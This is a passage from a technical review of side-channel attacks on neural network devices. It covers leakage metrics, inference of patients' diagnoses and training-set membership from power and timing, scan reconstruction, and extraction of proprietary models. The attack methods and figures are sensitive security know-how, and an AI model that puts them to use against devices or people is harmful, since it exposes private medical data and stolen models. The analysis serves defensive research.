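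A reliable maximum for the leakage would be valuable because Fano's inequality can also convert it into a maximum for an attack's accuracy. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) uses the inequality this way to bound the success rate of attacks on encryption. If a trace leaks at most 0.5 bits about ten equally common classes, no attack on that trace can be right more than about 42% of the time. A maximum of 0.1 bits still allows 23%, more than twice the 10% expected from guessing. Béguinot and Rioul (2025), in *From Information Leakage to Rank Statistics in Side-Channel Attacks*, derive similar limits on the position of the right answer in an attacker's ranked list of guesses.

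### When the sensitive outcome is rare

If a screening device returns "negative" for 99% of patients, someone who always guesses "negative" is right 99% of the time without measuring anything. Fano's inequality correctly gives a minimum leak of zero in this case if one uses the real entropy of the outcome, 0.081 bits. Treating the two outcomes as equally common would put the entropy at one bit and wrongly give a minimum leak of 0.92 bits.

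Now suppose an attacker measures the power during 10,000 screenings and gets these results:

| Device's outcome | Attacker guesses positive | Attacker guesses negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 |
| Negative | 495 | 9,405 |

The attacker's accuracy is 95%, lower than the 99% achieved by always guessing "negative", yet the attacker has found 90 of the 100 positive patients. Of the 585 people the attacker suspects, 15% are positive, compared with 1% of all patients. Balanced accuracy is 92.5%, against a baseline of 50%. This shows the leak clearly but may overstate it, because 85% of the attacker's suspicions are wrong.

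The guesses carry 0.033 bits of mutual information, far less than the 1.16 bits of the microcontroller experiment but 41% of all the information in the outcome. Fano's inequality does not detect this leak, because at 95% accuracy the minimum it gives is below zero. Estimates from accuracy can also be too high. One method that Gupta and colleagues tested takes the midpoint between the minimum and maximum information that an error rate allows. It gives 0.14 bits for a device that leaks nothing and returns its two outcomes 70% and 30% of the time. Gupta and colleagues warn that the method causes false alarms on unbalanced data.

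Mutual information is an average over all patients, so a severe leak about a few of them barely affects it. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) recommends maximal leakage, which does not depend on how common each outcome is. For each possible observation, one takes its highest probability under any outcome, then adds these probabilities and takes the logarithm. In the screening example, a positive guess is most likely when the outcome is positive (0.90), and a negative guess when it is negative (0.95). The maximal leakage is log₂(0.90 + 0.95) = 0.89 bits, about 27 times the mutual information. The paper leaves open whether this measure is too pessimistic in practice. For a disease that most patients would want to keep private, it is probably more relevant than an average dominated by healthy people.

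### What a leakage report should state

Two accuracy figures are comparable only if the reader knows how the researchers got them. A report should therefore give at least the following:

- The number of traces per input. A result from an average of 100 runs does not apply to an attacker who gets one. For Meyers's ordinary 256-neuron network, averaging 100 runs instead of ten raises the minimum leak from 0.94 to 1.16 bits if the digits are equally common.
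- The profiling data, including the number of traces and of different inputs, whether any test inputs also appeared in training, and whether the labels were predictions or true classes. The report should also explain how the researchers chose the attack classifier. For their membership attack, Sanjaya and Mishra chose Extra Trees using profiling data alone, which avoids picking whichever method happened to do best on the test.
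- The device split, meaning whether profiling and attack used the same chip. CESCA Lab's *side-channel analysis* calls the same chip the worst case for the device and two different chips the more realistic one.
- The baseline, with the frequency of every outcome in the test. A full confusion matrix is better still, because a reader can calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy and a minimum for the mutual information from it.
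- The uncertainty. With 1,000 test inputs, an accuracy of 62% has a margin of about 3 points, so the minimum leak could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.28 bits. The calculation should count different inputs rather than traces.

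## What a leaked outcome reveals about people and their data

For many classifiers, the outcome is what the person concerned would most want to keep private, even though it contains very little information. A perfect attack on a ten-class device gives the attacker at most 3.32 bits per run, less than half of what a single greyscale pixel can hold.

### When the label is the secret

When people run a classifier on sensitive data, the label is usually what they want to learn. A skin-cancer app returns "malignant", a face-recognition lock returns the name of the person at the door, and a sensor in a care home returns "fall". Someone who stole the skin photograph would still need a doctor or another model to interpret it, but the label needs no interpretation. Labels from a classifier that grades apples would not reveal private information like this, but *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against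 Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic et al., 2021) lists medicine, biometrics, defence and finance as typical areas where attacks on a network's data threaten privacy.

A classifier's label can leak even when its input is protected. A clinic might encrypt every scan in storage and in transit and delete it after the diagnosis, but the chip still has to decrypt the scan before classifying it, and its power consumption then depends on the scan and finally on the decision. Homomorphic encryption is an exception because it lets a server compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. The server never handles the scores or the label in readable form, so its power consumption cannot reveal them. Shukla and colleagues describe such methods as computationally intensive, which makes them a poor fit for a battery-powered sensor.

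Hiding the output does not help either, because the device must compute the label before it can encrypt or withhold it. Encryption also leaves the size and timing of data packets visible. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) cites Whisper Leak, an attack by McDonald and Bar Or that uses both to infer the topic of a chatbot prompt.

A device's behavior after the decision can be even more revealing. If a fall sensor switches on its radio only when it detects a fall, the burst of transmission power is far easier to spot than an argmax loop. To hide the alarm, the sensor would have to send an encrypted message of the same length after every classification.

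The label may be wrong. Suppose a condition affects 2% of the people screened, and a device detects 95% of cases but also flags 4% of healthy people. An attacker who reads a positive outcome correctly learns only that the person has about a one-in-three chance of having the condition. The result may still harm the person, for example if an employer learns of it. In other cases the decision is itself the private fact, as when a bank's model refuses someone a loan.

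### From a label to a person

An attacker can use the leak in four main ways:

- Direct disclosure: the attacker knows whose data the device is processing, and the label states something private about that person.
- Linkage: the attacker has labels without names and matches them to people using other information, such as appointment times.
- Attribute inference: the attacker works out a private fact about a person that the model used as an input.
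- Membership inference: the attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data.

Direct disclosure is the simplest case and mostly concerns personal devices, such as a wearable heart monitor with one owner. Linkage matters for shared devices. A clinic's scanner might process 40 patients a day, and its power traces contain no names, but someone who recorded the time of each trace and saw the appointment list could match most traces to patients.

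Linkage also lets an attacker combine several traces of the same person. Suppose a patient is scanned on five days and the classifier gives the same one of ten possible outcomes each time. An attacker who reads each trace with 62% accuracy, roughly what Sanjaya and Mishra achieved on a microcontroller, could pick the most common of the five readings. That choice would be right about 90% of the time if the errors were independent and spread evenly over the other nine outcomes. In practice the errors may not be independent, because scans of the same person are likely to resemble each other.

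### Reading the class from running time

The best-known attempt to show direct disclosure on a cloud server uses running time rather than power. Shukla and colleagues traced the leak to PyTorch's max-pooling loop in 2022, and *Whispering MLaaS* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2023) extended the work. Their attacker is another customer of the same machine-learning service who has an ordinary account on the server and does not know the model's weights. The attacker measures the running time with a standard Linux command that shows when the victim's process starts and stops.

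On an Intel Xeon processor, running time distinguished 42 of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and 4,222 of the 4,950 pairs in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A small neural network trained to identify the CIFAR-10 class from the timings was right 99.35% of the time.

That accuracy is for guesses based on 100 images of the same class, not on a single classification. The attack network received timings for all 100 images, each based on 500 runs, so one guess required 50,000 runs. Images must also have been reused, because the researchers built 1,000 examples of 100 images for each class, and CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class. Accuracy was 91% when four processes shared a processor core and about 83% when eight did, with each guess still combining 80 to 100 images of one class.

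Shukla and colleagues argue that such repetition is realistic because medical organisations often submit data in batches, citing a Covid-19 facility that checks all its patients daily. But a day's patients would normally include both positive and negative cases, and the researchers acknowledge that their attack works only when all the victim's inputs belong to the same class. The study is good evidence that the class affects running time, but weak evidence that an attacker could read one patient's result. The class here is that of the input, because the researchers grouped the images by their true labels.

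They suggest that an attacker could combine the successive decisions of Tesla's Autopilot, which uses PyTorch, to reconstruct a car's route. They did not test this, and a moving car would not classify thousands of images of one class in a row.

The max-pooling loop appears to be the cause. When the researchers rewrote it to perform the same assignments for every value, the attack's accuracy fell from 99.35% to 12%, close to guessing. Meta, which developed PyTorch, acknowledged their report as a valid issue in February 2022 but did not pay a reward.

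### Hidden facts about a person

A model's output can reveal facts about its input that an attacker cannot observe directly. Wei and colleagues cite an attack on a model for setting medicine doses, in which the attackers linked a patient's dose to the patient's genotype. According to Joud and colleagues, such attacks typically require the model's output and the non-sensitive part of the input. If a device hides its output, a side channel that leaks the outcome could give the attacker that output.

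The computation can also reveal a hidden input more directly. Some services add private information to a request before classifying it. A clinical service, for example, might receive a patient number and a few details, then fetch the rest of the record from its own database. The sender sees the label but not the record. Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREBLEED*, tried to infer the hidden information from the response time. This is another timing study, but the mechanism also affects power.

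The hidden value changes how many multiplications by zero the processor can skip. For example, Texas hospital records for one surgical procedure produced 4% more zeros than records for another and took less time to process.

The attacker first queries the service about people whose records he or she knows, then trains a classifier on the response times, the labels the service returns, and the non-secret facts about each person. The attacker then submits the target's identifier and times the response.

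For ten surgical procedures, the attack was correct about 61% of the time on Intel processors and 70.3% on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. It did worse on marital status (45% for five categories) and on the organ shown in a CT scan (25% for 11 organs). Among the surgical procedures, it identified 99.0% of caesarean sections and 97.8% of prostate operations, but only 23.8% of operations on blood vessels.

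The highest figures may not come from timing alone. An attacker who knows a patient's age and sex can already rule out a caesarean or a prostate operation for most people. Asher and colleagues calculate the attacker's advantage over random guessing, which does not show how well the same classifier would do without the response times.

The test of network size is better evidence for the timing leak. The attack's accuracy, apparently at choosing between two values, rose from 50.1% for a network with 336 parameters to 99.4% for one with about a million. In the larger network, the average times were 4.78 standard deviations apart. That gap alone would let an attacker choose correctly about 99% of the time.

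Asher and colleagues argue that the attack works remotely, because running times differ by 20,000 to 30,000 processor cycles, or 7 to 10 microseconds at 3 GHz. Internet delays usually vary by much more, so an attacker would probably have to average many queries about the same person, which the service could notice. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings and recommended software defences.

Someone measuring power would not have to deal with network delays. On Intel's accelerator, a matrix instruction used about 12 nanojoules when its inputs were all zeros and 15 when they were all ones. The same hidden facts should therefore affect a power trace, although Asher and colleagues did not try to recover them from one.

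### Who was in the training data

Whether someone's record was in a model's training data can be private even when the model's decisions are not. Joud and colleagues give the example of a model trained on people with a particular disease, where showing that someone's record was used reveals that the person has the disease. Maji and colleagues point out that some diagnostic models are specific to one patient, so the model itself contains private information about that patient.

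Membership inference is possible because networks usually do better on examples they were trained on, classifying them correctly more often and assigning higher probabilities to the right class. Most attacks need the model's probabilities or at least its label, but Sanjaya and Mishra used only power traces. Their attacker has physical access to the device and knows the candidate record's true class. The attacker submits the record and measures the device's power consumption during classification.

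For profiling, the attacker uses four substitute networks, or shadow models. Each one classifies 2,000 images from its training set and 2,000 new ones, which gives 16,000 traces with known answers. The attacker uses these traces to train a separate attack classifier for each class.

Sanjaya and Mishra tested the attack on two microcontrollers, the 32-bit STM32F3 and the 8-bit XMEGA, with four image datasets. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the other three have appeared in earlier experiments. The table gives the results for their fully connected networks. The last three columns show the AUC for telling members from non-members.

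| Images | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Power, STM32F3 | Power, XMEGA | Attacker sees the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 92.2% | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.658 |
| FashionMNIST | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.680 | 0.648 | 0.680 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.879 |
| CINIC10 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.907 | 0.893 | 0.945 |

Power consumption revealed almost as much as the probabilities did, and the two chips gave similar results. Convolutional networks leaked less, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.78.

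The leak was largest where the network did much better on its training images than on new ones, which is known as overfitting. Sanjaya and Mishra confirmed this by training digit classifiers on different numbers of images. With 200 training images, the accuracy gap was 29.6 percentage points and the AUC on the STM32F3 was 0.79. With 5,000, the gap was 5.1 points and the AUC was 0.57. A product trained on a large collection should therefore leak much less than the headline figure of 0.907 suggests, and the risk is greater for a hospital that trains a model on a few hundred scans.

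#### How much of this comes from the outcome

An attacker who can see the predicted label can simply guess "member" whenever the label is right. On the CINIC10 network, this guess was correct 86.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the power attack. The predicted label and the true class together therefore reveal most of what the power trace reveals about membership.

The attack must have used evidence in the trace beyond the predicted label. Recovering the label with 62.2% accuracy and checking it against the true label would give only about 72% accuracy on membership, assuming that the recovery errors are spread evenly over the other classes. Sanjaya and Mishra looked for this further evidence by using only images that the network classified correctly, and the AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.685 for CINIC10 and from 0.796 to 0.603 for CIFAR-10. The remaining leak may come from the network's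 confidence, which tends to be higher for images it has seen before.

To find where membership affects the trace, they fitted a normal distribution to the members' readings at each point and another to the non-members' readings. They then calculated the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If the two groups have means m₁ and m₀ and the same standard deviation s, it is

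D = (m₁ − m₀)² / (2s²)

Unlike a t-test, it also detects groups that differ only in their spread. This is how they located the peak near argmax.

Protecting argmax did not stop most of the attack in simulation. Sanjaya and Mishra simulated perfect protection by deleting the argmax segment from every trace before training and testing the attack classifier. For the CINIC10 network in the table, the AUC barely changed, from 0.9065 to 0.9060. The largest drop was in the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, from 0.746 to 0.674.

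The argmax segment alone gave an AUC of 0.873, but argmax processes scores that the last layer has just computed, so much of the same information appears twice in the trace.

#### What membership adds to what the attacker knows

The attacker must already have the person's record and know its true class, so membership reveals nothing new if the class is the only secret. But suppose an HIV clinic trains a model to detect pneumonia in its patients' chest X-rays. Someone who has a person's X-ray and knows whether it shows pneumonia could use the model to find out whether that person attended the clinic.

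Even then the attacker would often be wrong. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, the CINIC10 attack identified 19.7% of members. If one in every 100 candidates were really in the training data, only about one in six flagged candidates would be members.

The usual defence against membership inference is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the finished model. Shukla and colleagues argue that timing attacks can defeat it. They trained a network with differential privacy, and their timing attack identified the classes of 1,000 images with 99.25% accuracy. After they trained the network further with those images included, the same attack's accuracy fell to 82.32%, which they take as a sign that the images were in the training data.

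This does not show that differential privacy failed, because any further training changes the network's weights and therefore its timing. The researchers do not describe a control in which they retrained the network without the new images. Accuracy fell by at least ten points whether they added 10% of the images or 90%, with no trend in between, as one would expect if the retraining itself caused most of the change.

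In theory, the guarantee of differential privacy should extend to side channels. The time and power that a model uses to classify an input depend on the training data only through the finished model, so they have the same protection as the model. The guarantee protects individual records, but it becomes very weak for 1,000 records at once. It also does nothing for the person whose scan the device is classifying, because that scan is not training data. The timing attack that recovers an input's class worked just as well on networks trained with differential privacy.

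### Recovering the input itself

Other power attacks reconstruct the input. In *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a brain scan from the power consumption of an experimental chip that saves energy by multiplying numbers inside the memory that stores the weights. The chip ran the convolutions of VGG-16, an image classifier, on greyscale MRI scans. The researchers put a 10-ohm resistor in each of two supply lines and sampled the current 25 billion times a second.

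The chip processes its inputs one bit at a time, starting with the least significant, and draws more current when more of the bits are 1. For each position in the image, the researchers took the highest reading during each of the eight steps and rescaled the readings to values between 0 and 1. If a₀ is the value for the least significant bit and a₇ the value for the most significant, the estimated brightness is

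brightness = a₀ + 2a₁ + 4a₂ + … + 128a₇

On a scale where 1 means identical, the reconstructed scan's structural similarity to the original was 0.71 using one supply line and 0.68 using the other. Even perfect readings would have given only 0.92, because each estimate mixes a pixel with its neighbours. The published scores are for a single image. The method needs no labelled traces, but the attacker must know the chip's matrix size and the order in which it processes the bits.

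A reconstructed scan contains much more information than a label. It may show conditions the classifier was not built to detect, and the attacker can keep it and study it later. But a high similarity score does not guarantee that a small tumour is still visible in the reconstruction. Reconstruction also cannot directly show the device's decision, which may matter more than the scan if a doctor or an insurer acts on it.

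The two attacks use different parts of the trace. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues needed only the first layer, so a defence that protects that layer could prevent reconstruction and leave the decision exposed. Reconstruction also extends beyond pictures; Etim and colleagues cite recent work that recovered audio from an FPGA accelerator.

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing one token, a word or part of a word, from a large vocabulary, so an attacker who recovers every choice has recovered the reply. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* uses electromagnetic emissions rather than power consumption to target the layer that scores the candidate tokens. Earlier, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that different tokens produce distinguishable electromagnetic traces on a Raspberry Pi 5.

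### Where an attacker could do this

To learn something about a particular person from a power trace, an attacker normally needs access to the signal, a similar device for profiling, and a way to tie the trace to that person. How easily an attacker can get all three depends on the product:

| Deployment | Access to the signal | Profiling device | Tie to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable or home medical device | Someone who can handle or tamper with it | Buy the same model | Usually one known owner |
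| Smart lock or outdoor camera | Passers-by may reach it | Buy the same model | Watch who comes to the door |
| Phone | Malicious app or nearby antenna | Buy the same model | Usually one known owner |
| Hospital scanner | Staff and maintenance contractors | Hard to get if the hospital trained its own model | Appointment list |
| Cloud server | Administrator, or another customer on the same chip | Rent similar hardware, but the model may be secret | Often only an account name |

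Mass-produced personal devices meet the conditions best. To learn a heart monitor owner's future results, an attacker has to hide a recorder in the monitor and return it, or supply a monitor that already contains one, because a stolen monitor no longer measures its owner. An attacker who can do that may find it easier to read the screen or the companion app. A power attack makes most sense when the device sends its results only in encrypted form or keeps them in protected memory.

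Software could remove the need for physical access. Sanjaya and Mishra cite a 2026 membership attack in which an ordinary Android app read a phone's energy use through standard system interfaces. But the attacker also had to add specially prepared examples to the model's training data.

The profiling data do not have to match the victim's exactly. Sanjaya and Mishra's attack classifier had an AUC of 0.906 against the CINIC10 network when trained on CINIC10 traces, and 0.860 when trained on CIFAR-10 traces. Those two datasets contain photographs of similar objects, but when the datasets were less similar, the results were often close to guessing. The CINIC10 attack also tolerated noise fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.85 even when the added artificial noise was as large as the variation in the trace.

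Membership inference is easier in one respect, because the victim does not have to be using the device. If every unit of a product contains the same trained model, the attacker can buy one, submit the victim's record and measure the power consumption at home. The attacker chose the record, so they already know whose data produced the trace. But they must first obtain the record, which limits the attack mainly to people who already handle such data.

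Attacks on cloud servers are the hardest to justify, because administrators rarely need them and customers do not yet share FPGAs. Many servers also classify inputs from several people at once to save money, so the power trace combines their outcomes. The attacker would have to separate these outcomes before linking any of them to a person.

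## What a leaked outcome gives away of the proprietary model

A single label reveals almost nothing about a network with thousands of weights, but a rival company can collect many labels. Suppose a heart monitor classifies heartbeats and sends the encrypted results to its maker. A rival can buy a monitor and play recorded heart signals into it, but cannot see the resulting labels, which the rival would need to train a copy. If the monitor's power consumption reveals the labels, the rival can train a copy on thousands of labeled recordings.

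This works only if the device hides its labels, the rival can choose the device's inputs, the power readings are accurate enough, and a copy trained on labels is worth having. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately.

### Imitation

The simplest way to copy a model is to record its labels for many inputs and train a second network, called a substitute, to give the same labels. Zhang, Ding and Fei, in *Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel*, call this learning-based extraction. They note that it suits large networks, because the attacker does not have to recover each weight, but that the copy may behave differently from the original on unusual inputs.

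A copy can be judged by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, or by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. Two classifiers of digits that are each 98% accurate may agree on as few as 96% of pictures. A rival building a competing product needs only accuracy. Fidelity matters to someone using the copy to study the original, for example to prepare a membership inference attack or to find adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them.

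In a 2023 study of a digit classifier on a microcontroller, Coqueret, Sentieys and their co-authors trained a substitute with the same architecture as the original, using 6,000 pictures that the device had labelled. Of the adversarial examples they built to fool the substitute, 56.61% also fooled the original. This rate is sometimes enough for an attacker, but it does not measure how good the copy was, and they do not report how often the two networks agreed.

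The labels' value to a rival depends on what they would otherwise cost. Anyone can label handwritten digits by eye, so a digit classifier's labels are worth very little. Labelling heart rhythms takes a cardiologist, so a rival who recovers a heart monitor's labels for 10,000 recordings gains expertise that the monitor's maker paid for.

Reading the labels from power is also circular. A profiled attack needs traces with known outcomes, preferably from the same network. A copier who can see those outcomes already has the labels, and one who cannot has to profile a different network, in which case the attack may fail. In the electromagnetic experiments by Liu and colleagues, just compiling the same network into a different circuit reduced the attack to chance accuracy. A copier can avoid this problem if the chip runs an argmax loop that can be read by eye, because the loop works the same way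 for any network.

### Copying from noisy labels

Sanjaya and Mishra inferred a microcontroller's predictions with about 62% accuracy. At that rate, someone copying the model with 10,000 queries would get about 6,200 correct labels and 3,800 wrong ones, without knowing which were wrong. The device would have to run 50,000 times, because Sanjaya and Mishra averaged five runs per input.

Wrong labels do less harm if they are random. Suppose the device labels 1,000 pictures "4", and the attacker's errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. The attacker then labels about 620 of the pictures "4" and gives about 42 pictures each of the other labels. A substitute trained on these pictures will mostly learn to answer "4", because the wrong labels follow no pattern. It can agree with the original much more than 62% of the time, although it needs more pictures than it would with clean labels.

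The copier could also read each picture five times and keep the most common answer, which would be right about 90% of the time if the errors were independent. The same 10,000 readings would then label 2,000 pictures, about 1,800 of them correctly. But the substitute would be trained on fewer pictures, so this is not necessarily a better use of the readings.

Repeating the measurement does not help when the attack systematically confuses two classes. Suppose that at the most informative point in the trace, the device draws an average of 10.0 milliwatts for pictures it labels "4" and 10.2 for those it labels "9". The attack guesses "9" for any reading above 10.1. For one heavily inked picture that the device labels "4", it draws an average of 10.15. Single readings scatter widely, so some fall below 10.1 and the attack is sometimes right. The average of 1,000 readings is very close to 10.15,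 so an attack that uses it is wrong every time.

Meyers's ordinary 256-neuron network seems to have had this problem, since averaging more runs improved the recovery rate only a little. A copy trained on such labels learns the same errors. If the attacker reads most of the device's 4s as 9s, the copy will classify 4s as 9s, however many examples it is trained on.

A copier who has a confusion matrix from profiling can correct some of these errors. Suppose that, in the matrix, the device's 4s read as 9s 55% of the time and its 9s do so 90% of the time. If a group of similar pictures reads as 9 about 55% of the time, the pictures are probably 4s. The correction fails if both classes produce the same mix of readings. It also fails for pictures like the inky 4, where the error depends on the individual picture rather than its class.

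### Recovering the weights from labels alone

Imitation gives an approximate copy. Cryptographers have also developed methods that calculate a network's weights from its outputs on chosen inputs. This is harder in the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only labels and no scores.

These methods rely on the ReLU activation function. As long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, the network is a single linear formula, and the boundary between two labels is flat. When a neuron switches, the formula changes and the boundary usually bends. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them to find a point on the boundary, then follows the boundary until it bends.

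The bends caused by one neuron reveal where it switches. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x − y + 1) switches along the line 2x − y + 1 = 0. That line gives the attacker the ratio of the weights. It doesn't give their overall scale, but the next layer can compensate for that. It also doesn't give their sign, because ReLU(−2x + y − 1) switches along the same line but is active on the other side, and a wrong sign ruins the copy.

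*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack that could in theory produce an equivalent network from labels alone. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Carlini and colleagues avoided this exponential growth in theory with *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). In their experiments on trained networks, however, they found the neurons' signs by looking inside the network, which a real attacker could not do.

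Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the complete attack on trained networks using only labels. They work out each sign by comparing the direction of the neuron's recovered weights with the directions in which the two flat pieces of boundary beside each bend face. This requires no further queries. They tested it on small networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer:

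| Hidden layers | Training data | Parameters | Labels needed | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Handwritten digits | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| 6 | Handwritten digits | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| 4 | Pictures of clothing | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| 6 | Pictures of clothing | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

Agreement between the copies and the original models was measured on 100,000 inputs of random noise, which does not directly show how the copies would treat real pictures. The recovered weights are better evidence of how closely the copies match. The attack recovered every neuron except those never or almost never active, and after scaling, each recovered set of hidden-layer weights was within 0.00001 of the original.

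The number of labels is the main practical limit. At 1,000 classifications a second, collecting 5.3 billion labels would take two months, and 106 billion would take more than three years. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network is fully connected and calculates with high precision. A camera's classifier usually takes pixels with 256 possible values. The attacker can halve the distance between two values of such a pixel at most eight times, far too few to locate a bend precisely.

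Researchers are relaxing some of these conditions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 from 2.1 billion labels in 12.65 hours. This was the first label-only attack on a network with max-pooling. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know.

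Depth may be a more lasting obstacle. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack unless the attacker recovers its parameters. The direct way to recover them is to find inputs where the neuron switches off, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. To avoid this, they propose recovering the neuron's weights from the points where neurons in the next layer switch on or off.

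None of these attacks would work with labels that are right 62% of the time. Locating a boundary point to within a billionth of the starting distance takes about 30 midpoint tests, and one wrong label sends the search into the wrong half. At 62% accuracy, the chance of getting 30 correct labels in a row is less than one in a million. Even at 99% accuracy, it is only 74%. The attacker could repeat each test, but that would multiply a query count already in the billions. A clean reading of the argmax loop might be accurate enough, but Wu and colleagues do not report its error rate.

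### Recovering more than the label

If an attacker copying the model recovers the scores as well as the label, they learn how close each class came to being chosen. Ten 8-bit scores can hold up to 80 bits of information, compared with 3.32 bits for a label.

In a 2023 study, Coqueret, Sentieys and their co-authors recovered the scores from the electromagnetic emissions of the NNOM library's softmax function, in order to produce adversarial examples for a device that reveals nothing about its output. Their best attack, which used a neural network, recovered all ten scores within five traces of the same input. A simpler statistical method averaged only 66% success after 11 traces and failed every time on one of the scores. The recovered scores let them build adversarial examples directly against the original network, and the network misclassified every one. The attack required 1.9 million profiling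 traces.

This attack may avoid the circular problem of profiling because the softmax function does not depend on the network that produced the scores. A copier can therefore profile it with their own network. The researchers expect one profile to work for any network that uses NNOM on the same type of chip, although they tested only one network. They also suggest using the recovered scores for model extraction but did not try it. Methods that calculate weights from scores usually need the scores to many decimal places, so 8-bit scores would probably be more useful for imitating the model than for calculating its weights.

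The network's internal state is even more useful to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues used Intel's RAPL energy counters to find out which ReLU neurons were active in a network running inside SGX, Intel's protected memory, on a computer whose operating system the attacker controls. They wanted to reduce the number of queries needed to recover the weights, and they assume that the attacker also sees the network's numerical outputs. For a network with 1,110 parameters, they needed at most about 2,000 queries, compared with about 228,000 for an earlier method that used only the outputs.

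Researchers have attacked LeNet-5 with all three kinds of access, and the results give a rough idea of how much each kind helps an attacker. The figure for outputs alone comes from an earlier attack that Chen and colleagues use for comparison.

| What the attacker sees | What the attack recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| Numerical outputs | Convolutional layers | 164 million |
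| Numerical outputs and which neurons are active | Whole network | Up to 122,000 |

The RAPL attack is slower than the last figure suggests. To get a usable reading for one neuron, Zhang and colleagues had to make the processor repeat the same instructions ten million times, and they took three readings per neuron. Each reading used roughly 1,350 joules, which would take a desktop processor drawing 65 watts about 20 seconds. Reading all 40 hidden neurons of the 1,110-parameter network for 2,000 queries would therefore take about two months. Intel's 2020 microcode update should also prevent the attack.

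Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, obtained the same kind of information from a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions. The chip's ReLU function takes the same time for positive and negative numbers, but the emissions still reveal the sign because the function combines each positive number with a mask of 32 ones and each negative number with a mask of 32 zeros, and the two masks have very different Hamming weights. The attack sorts the traces into two groups without any profiling.

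An attacker who can tell when each neuron switches can solve the network one layer at a time, which is much easier than solving it all at once. Coqueret and colleagues copied a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters, and the copy gave the same label as the original 93.2% of the time. For a shortened version of MobileNet, a convolutional network designed for phones, the figure was 88.4%. The shortened version had only 5,234 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about full-sized networks.

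A leaked outcome could help an attacker copy the model's last layer, which the method does not recover. That layer has no ReLU, so its neurons have no switching points to find. The researchers instead trained a replacement for it on the labels that the device returned. If a device did not return labels, an attacker could still recover every other layer with this method but would need the outcomes from a side channel to finish the copy.

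### When the outputs are already visible

Many products already show their labels. A plant-identification app displays the name of the plant, and some cloud services also return the scores. Someone copying the model can record these answers without measurement errors. The same is true when a device's behaviour reveals the answer, as when a smart lock opens. In these cases, learning the outcomes from power consumption gives the copier nothing new, and the larger threat is an attack that recovers the architecture or the weights directly.

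Where a device hides its outputs, someone who can measure its power well enough to read its decisions may be able to use the same equipment to try to extract its weights instead. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, gives the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its model.

Every weight-recovery method in the survey either determines the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already knows it. An attacker can often identify the type and number of layers from the shape of a power trace. Meyers also found that traces from an FPGA accelerator reveal its folding, or how many times it reuses each circuit within a layer.

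Recovering the weights is harder because errors accumulate from layer to layer. To attack the second layer, an attacker has to calculate its inputs, which requires the weights of the first. Horváth and colleagues conclude from simulations that this makes existing methods inefficient.

*Guess My Weight*, published in October 2026, attacked a network with 67 weights on a microcontroller and recovered one of them, 1.43, with all 32 bits correct. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 power traces and every time with 263 or more, after 50,000 traces of profiling on the same board. It targeted the easiest weight, which is used in the first multiplication of each run, where the attacker controls the other number. Even if every weight were this easy, a 99% success rate for each would give only about a 51% chance of recovering all 67.

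Graphics processors are a more valuable target because large models run on them. An earlier attack, BarraCUDA, used electromagnetic emissions to recover weights from a GPU's general-purpose cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended this to Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern GPUs. The target was a network with two convolutional layers on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. The attack needs fewer measurements than BarraCUDA, partly because it models the energy use of 32 parallel threads together rather than one. It also combines several intermediate results that depend on the same weight.

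From one metre away and through glass, Horvath and colleagues also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card running a language model. They describe this part of their work as exploratory, and it falls far short of stealing a model with billions of weights. However, they point out that a thief may not need to steal every weight. Many companies adapt a freely available model with a technique called LoRA, which changes only a small subset of the weights, so the thief can download the rest.

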